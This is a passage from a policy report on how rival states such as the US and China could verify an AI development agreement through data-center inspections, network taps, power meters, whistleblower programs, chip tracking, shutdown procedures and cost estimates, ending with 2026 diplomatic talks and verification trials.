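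China and the United States would both need new laws to give independent evaluators continuing access to a model during its development. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that serve the public. But China has no rule giving independent outsiders continuing access, and American proposals for such evaluators aren't law either.

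The secretariat would send a team with members from both sides and from other countries to check the building. The owner could black out guard posts and alarm wiring on the drawings, but not the routes of cables, pipes and ducts. The team would watch the builders lay the conduits, and it would keep its photographs in an on-site safe that opens only with keys from both sides. In an existing building, the team would have to search for anything it hadn't been able to watch being installed.

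Each side would distrust monitoring devices made by the other. If a tap has to come from the verifier, the verifier could bring ten identical ones and let the owner choose which to take apart in its own laboratory and which to install. The verifier then couldn't keep a tap with a hidden transmitter from being inspected. The owner could still miss a flaw inside a chip, so it also gets a copy of everything the tap sends.

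After that, the taps send hashes, the sensors send only alarms, and the owner reports its chips and declared runs. Mixed teams make routine visits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how nuclear inspectors decide how often to visit a facility based on its type, the material it holds and how much passes through. For AI, that would mean more visits to a large training site than to a small one that answers customers' queries.

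Governments would find it hard to agree on how many extra visits to allow when they suspect a violation. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always be used to distinguish a test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The talks on a full ban failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which most needed inspection.

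Suppose a rival has 20 suspicious buildings, one of which contains a violation. Three random inspections would find the violation 15 percent of the time, and seven would find it 35 percent of the time. Good intelligence about where to look would help more than the four extra inspections.

| Stage | Who acts | What the site's owner gives up | What the checking side gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site conditions | The two governments | Bases and mixed-use buildings | Checks on computing below the threshold |
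| Plans and construction | Mixed team | Secrecy of cable and pipe routes | A view of guard posts and alarms |
| Monitors | One side supplies, the other tests | A hall free of foreign devices | Secrecy about how its devices work |
| Routine data | Monitors and owner report to the secretariat | The volume and timing of its traffic | The traffic itself |
| Inspections | Mixed team | The right to refuse entry | Unlimited visits |
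| Alarm or lost signal | Secretariat, then governments | Some computing time | The right to accuse at once |
| Exit | The departing state, under supervision | The ability to leave overnight | Its equipment on the site |

A state that leads in AI has the most to lose from this package. Daley concedes that a leader won't join if it expects a lasting and decisive advantage, because early warning would only help the other side respond. But a leader less sure of its position would benefit from the agreement by learning of a rival's breakthrough before it had to face the result.

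The state that is behind could object that the inventory shows its enemy which buildings to bomb and which suppliers to sanction. The secretariat could keep exact locations confidential and publish only totals, although satellites already reveal the largest sites. Access to chips would be a stronger incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting states import advanced chips only if they accept international safeguards. This would work better on countries that can't make their own chips than on China, which is building an industry to do so.

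### Six layers, and what happens when one fails

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three that use equipment and three that rely on people. Each layer could in principle check compliance with a whole agreement, from declared computing jobs to hidden data centers.

| Layer | How it can fail | What might still expose the violation |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The owner extracts a key, or the maker hid a flaw | Taps and power meters outside the chip |
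| Network taps | Data leave by an undeclared cable | Power meters; the technician who laid the cable |
| Power meters and other sensors | A hidden job fits within the margin of error | Re-running sampled jobs; staff |
| Whistleblowers | Only a few loyal people know | Taps, meters and intelligence |
| Interviews with staff | People lie well | Records that contradict them |
| National intelligence | The state hides its work, or others doubt the evidence | A visit to the suspected building |

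If each of the six layers has a 30 percent chance a year of exposing a violation, and they fail independently, together they have an 88 percent chance. Losing one layer lowers this only to 83 percent. But a state that expels the inspectors and cuts the monitors' cables disables all three technical layers at once, which lowers the chance to 66 percent. The real figure could then be lower still, because frightened staff may stop talking.

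Baker and colleagues warn that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Six good ways of checking declared jobs therefore help little if the search for hidden data centers is poor.

The layers also differ in readiness. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical ones until research advances, while whistleblower programs and interviews need little preparation. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) finds that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but others only after major investment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scale of audits whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's creators did not consider that level feasible yet, but a full agreement between rivals would need something close to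 it.

### Malfunction or cheating?

If a site has 1,000 taps, cameras and sensors, and each gives a false alarm once in ten years, the site will have 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. If the owner cheats about once in 20 years and sets off one alarm each time, only one alarm in 2,000 is genuine. Cankaya warns against escalating on unclear technical evidence, citing the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

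The steps of increasing disclosure that Cankaya wants could run as follows:

1. Within hours, site staff and a resident inspector check the device against a duplicate and replace it. The faulty one goes into a sealed box.
2. If the duplicate also raised the alarm, the owner opens the records for that period in the evaluation room.
3. If the records don't explain it, a mixed team searches the hall and interviews the people who were on duty.
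4. Until the team finishes, the owner switches off the affected racks and a meter confirms that they are off.
5. The secretariat reports one of three findings to both governments: a malfunction, a violation, or an unexplained event.

The third finding matters because a patient cheat would try to make every violation look like a broken sensor. Statistics can limit this. If 100 sensor failures are expected a year, chance alone would rarely produce more than 130. A site that exceeded this would get more visits, even if nobody had proved a violation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly proposes that a state that breaks the rules should first have to fix the problem and accept closer monitoring.

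Refusing entry would be more suspicious than a camera that stops transmitting, because it has far fewer innocent explanations. Baker and colleagues note that when a state won't cooperate with nuclear inspections, others can presume it is hiding a violation.

### Inspectors as spies

Daley's main warning is that progress on one part of verification can make another part worse. Better analysis software finds more violations in the same data, but also more secrets. The owner then releases less data, which leaves more doubt, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand more access. An agreement would therefore have to specify what inspectors may do with the data as well as what they may collect.

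Inspectors from a third country could ease the suspicion. In September 2026 the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposed that Australia provide the verification. But China might not regard a close American ally as neutral, so a team with members from several regions would be easier to accept. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests that the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centers for the most sensitive computing. These centers could house shared evaluation rooms if owners agreed to send their secrets there.

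### Undeclared sites and the people who know about them

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites may miss small data centers because their cooling equipment doesn't stand out. A building for 10,000 H100s is small enough that its cooling equipment looks odd. With 1,000 H100s, the coolers resemble those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container about 12 meters long. If a state actively hides the site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed.

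Visiting every candidate site is practical only for larger data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ten teams that each visited one building a day could cover those above 10 megawatts in about four months at most, but covering all those above 0.1 megawatts could take more than eight years.

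Tracing chips is more promising. Researchers at Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. That is still more than enough for a large secret project, so the parties would need a full count when the agreement starts. Scher and Thiergart also prefer to track chips, because it may become possible to train one model across many small sites. Few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, so tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones.

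Employees may know about a site that satellites cannot find. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues want whistleblower programs to cover only violations and to keep reports out of public view. How well these programs work depends on how many people know about a concealed violation and how loyal those people are.

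Whistleblowing also conflicts with the SL5 draft, which requires staff in sensitive jobs to report foreign contacts and lets the company monitor those staff. Those rules would catch a spy selling model weights, but also an engineer who wanted to tell inspectors about a hidden data hall. The agreement would have to exempt contact with the secretariat. Inspectors could interview randomly chosen staff in private on every visit, so that a meeting with an informant wouldn't stand out. People who report a violation would need a safe country to move to with their families, since they may be accusing their own government.

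### Who can switch the site off, and who can leave

Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt. An operator can cut the power to all the chips in a building from a single point. Their study doesn't settle who should have the authority to order a shutdown.

If the rival controlled a shutdown switch, it could use the switch in a crisis, and a hacker who stole the rival's keys could use it at any time. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any use of the monitoring equipment for enforcement. Between rivals, the safer arrangement is for the secretariat to request a shutdown, the owner's staff to carry it out, and the verifier to confirm it with its meters. The owner can still refuse, but everyone will see that it has refused.

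If the host is friendly, the exporter may want chips that stop working when their permits expire. The host could accept this for stolen or moved chips, but would have good reason to reject its use to apply pressure in a trade dispute. The model's owner should always be able to stop the model and erase its weights, even if the host objects.

If a site that costs $50 billion has to earn back its price in five years, each day it is shut down costs about $27 million. The parties should therefore switch off only the racks under suspicion, limit how long they stay off, and agree in advance who pays for a false alarm.

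Either state could eventually leave, as North Korea left its nuclear commitments. Six months' notice would give the other side time to respond, but only if the taps keep running until the last day. Both sides would then check the monitors for stored secrets, and the departing state would return them to their makers. An agreement between rivals can provide warning of a breakout, but the departing state would keep its chips and everything it had learned.

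### What $500 million would buy

Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it adds less than 10 percent to the cost of the hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. For an illustrative one-gigawatt site that costs $50 billion, 1 percent is $500 million. If the site has 6,000 racks with 72 GPUs each, the estimates for individual measures scale up as follows.

| Measure | Cost at this site | Basis |
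|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge | About $2 million | Estimate for 200,000 GPUs |
| Drives for a year of outgoing traffic | Up to €97 million | Pessimistic estimate for 100,000 GPUs |
| Enclosures, filters and noise generators | $26 million to $113 million | MIRI's estimate per eight racks |
| Taps on storage links | $150 million to $250 million | 0.3 to 0.5 percent of the site's cost |
| Taps between chips | $100 million to $750 million | 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the site's cost |
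| Taking ten racks apart | $40 million | $4 million per rack |
| Guards and inspectors for five years | About $200 million | Assumes 210 guards and 30 inspectors |
| Construction checks, evaluation room, secretariat, whistleblower program, search for hidden sites | No estimate | — |

The staffing figure assumes 50 guard posts staffed around the clock, with yearly costs of $150,000 per guard and $300,000 per inspector. Without the drives and the taps between chips, the measures cost $420 million to $605 million, so the budget is about enough for a basic system. Taps between chips could more than double the total. The items without an estimate might also be expensive, though many sites could share the secretariat and the search for hidden data centers.

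Lost computing time could matter even more. At $10 billion a year, a 43-minute memory wipe each month costs about $10 million a year. A 24-hour wipe each month costs about $330 million a year and would use up the whole budget in 18 months.

The friendly case is much cheaper. A worldwide network of timing servers costs at most $12.5 million a year, and the auditor needs no taps or evaluation room. But it still needs staff, and the administration requested only $450 million for all of BIS in fiscal year 2027. Spread over five years, the verification budget for this single site would exceed a fifth of that amount each year.

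### Talks and trials in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI incidents, but not about inspections. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials on September 20 and left chip export controls out of the talks. Within a week, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ - Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* noted that they didn't explain what counts as an incident or which agencies would use the channel. Trump stated the leader's objection directly at the time, telling reporters that the United States wouldn't slow down and didn't want to share its advances while it was far ahead.

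In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Other governments had asked for more in September, when leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

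Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the two powers on the pace of AI development. He proposes an international standards body modeled on those in global finance. Such a body could write the rules for accrediting auditors. The friendly package needs these rules, and rivals could adopt them later.

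Engineers have made more progress on verification than diplomats have. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running jobs on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing is fitting monitors to H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including the failures.

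Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets targets for an 18-month trial. The monitors must detect when someone moves the GPUs or sends more traffic than the rules allow, and must estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. That accuracy would be good for a first trial, but if the monitors consistently underestimated computing by 10 percent across the one-gigawatt site, they could miss the work of about 43,000 GPUs.
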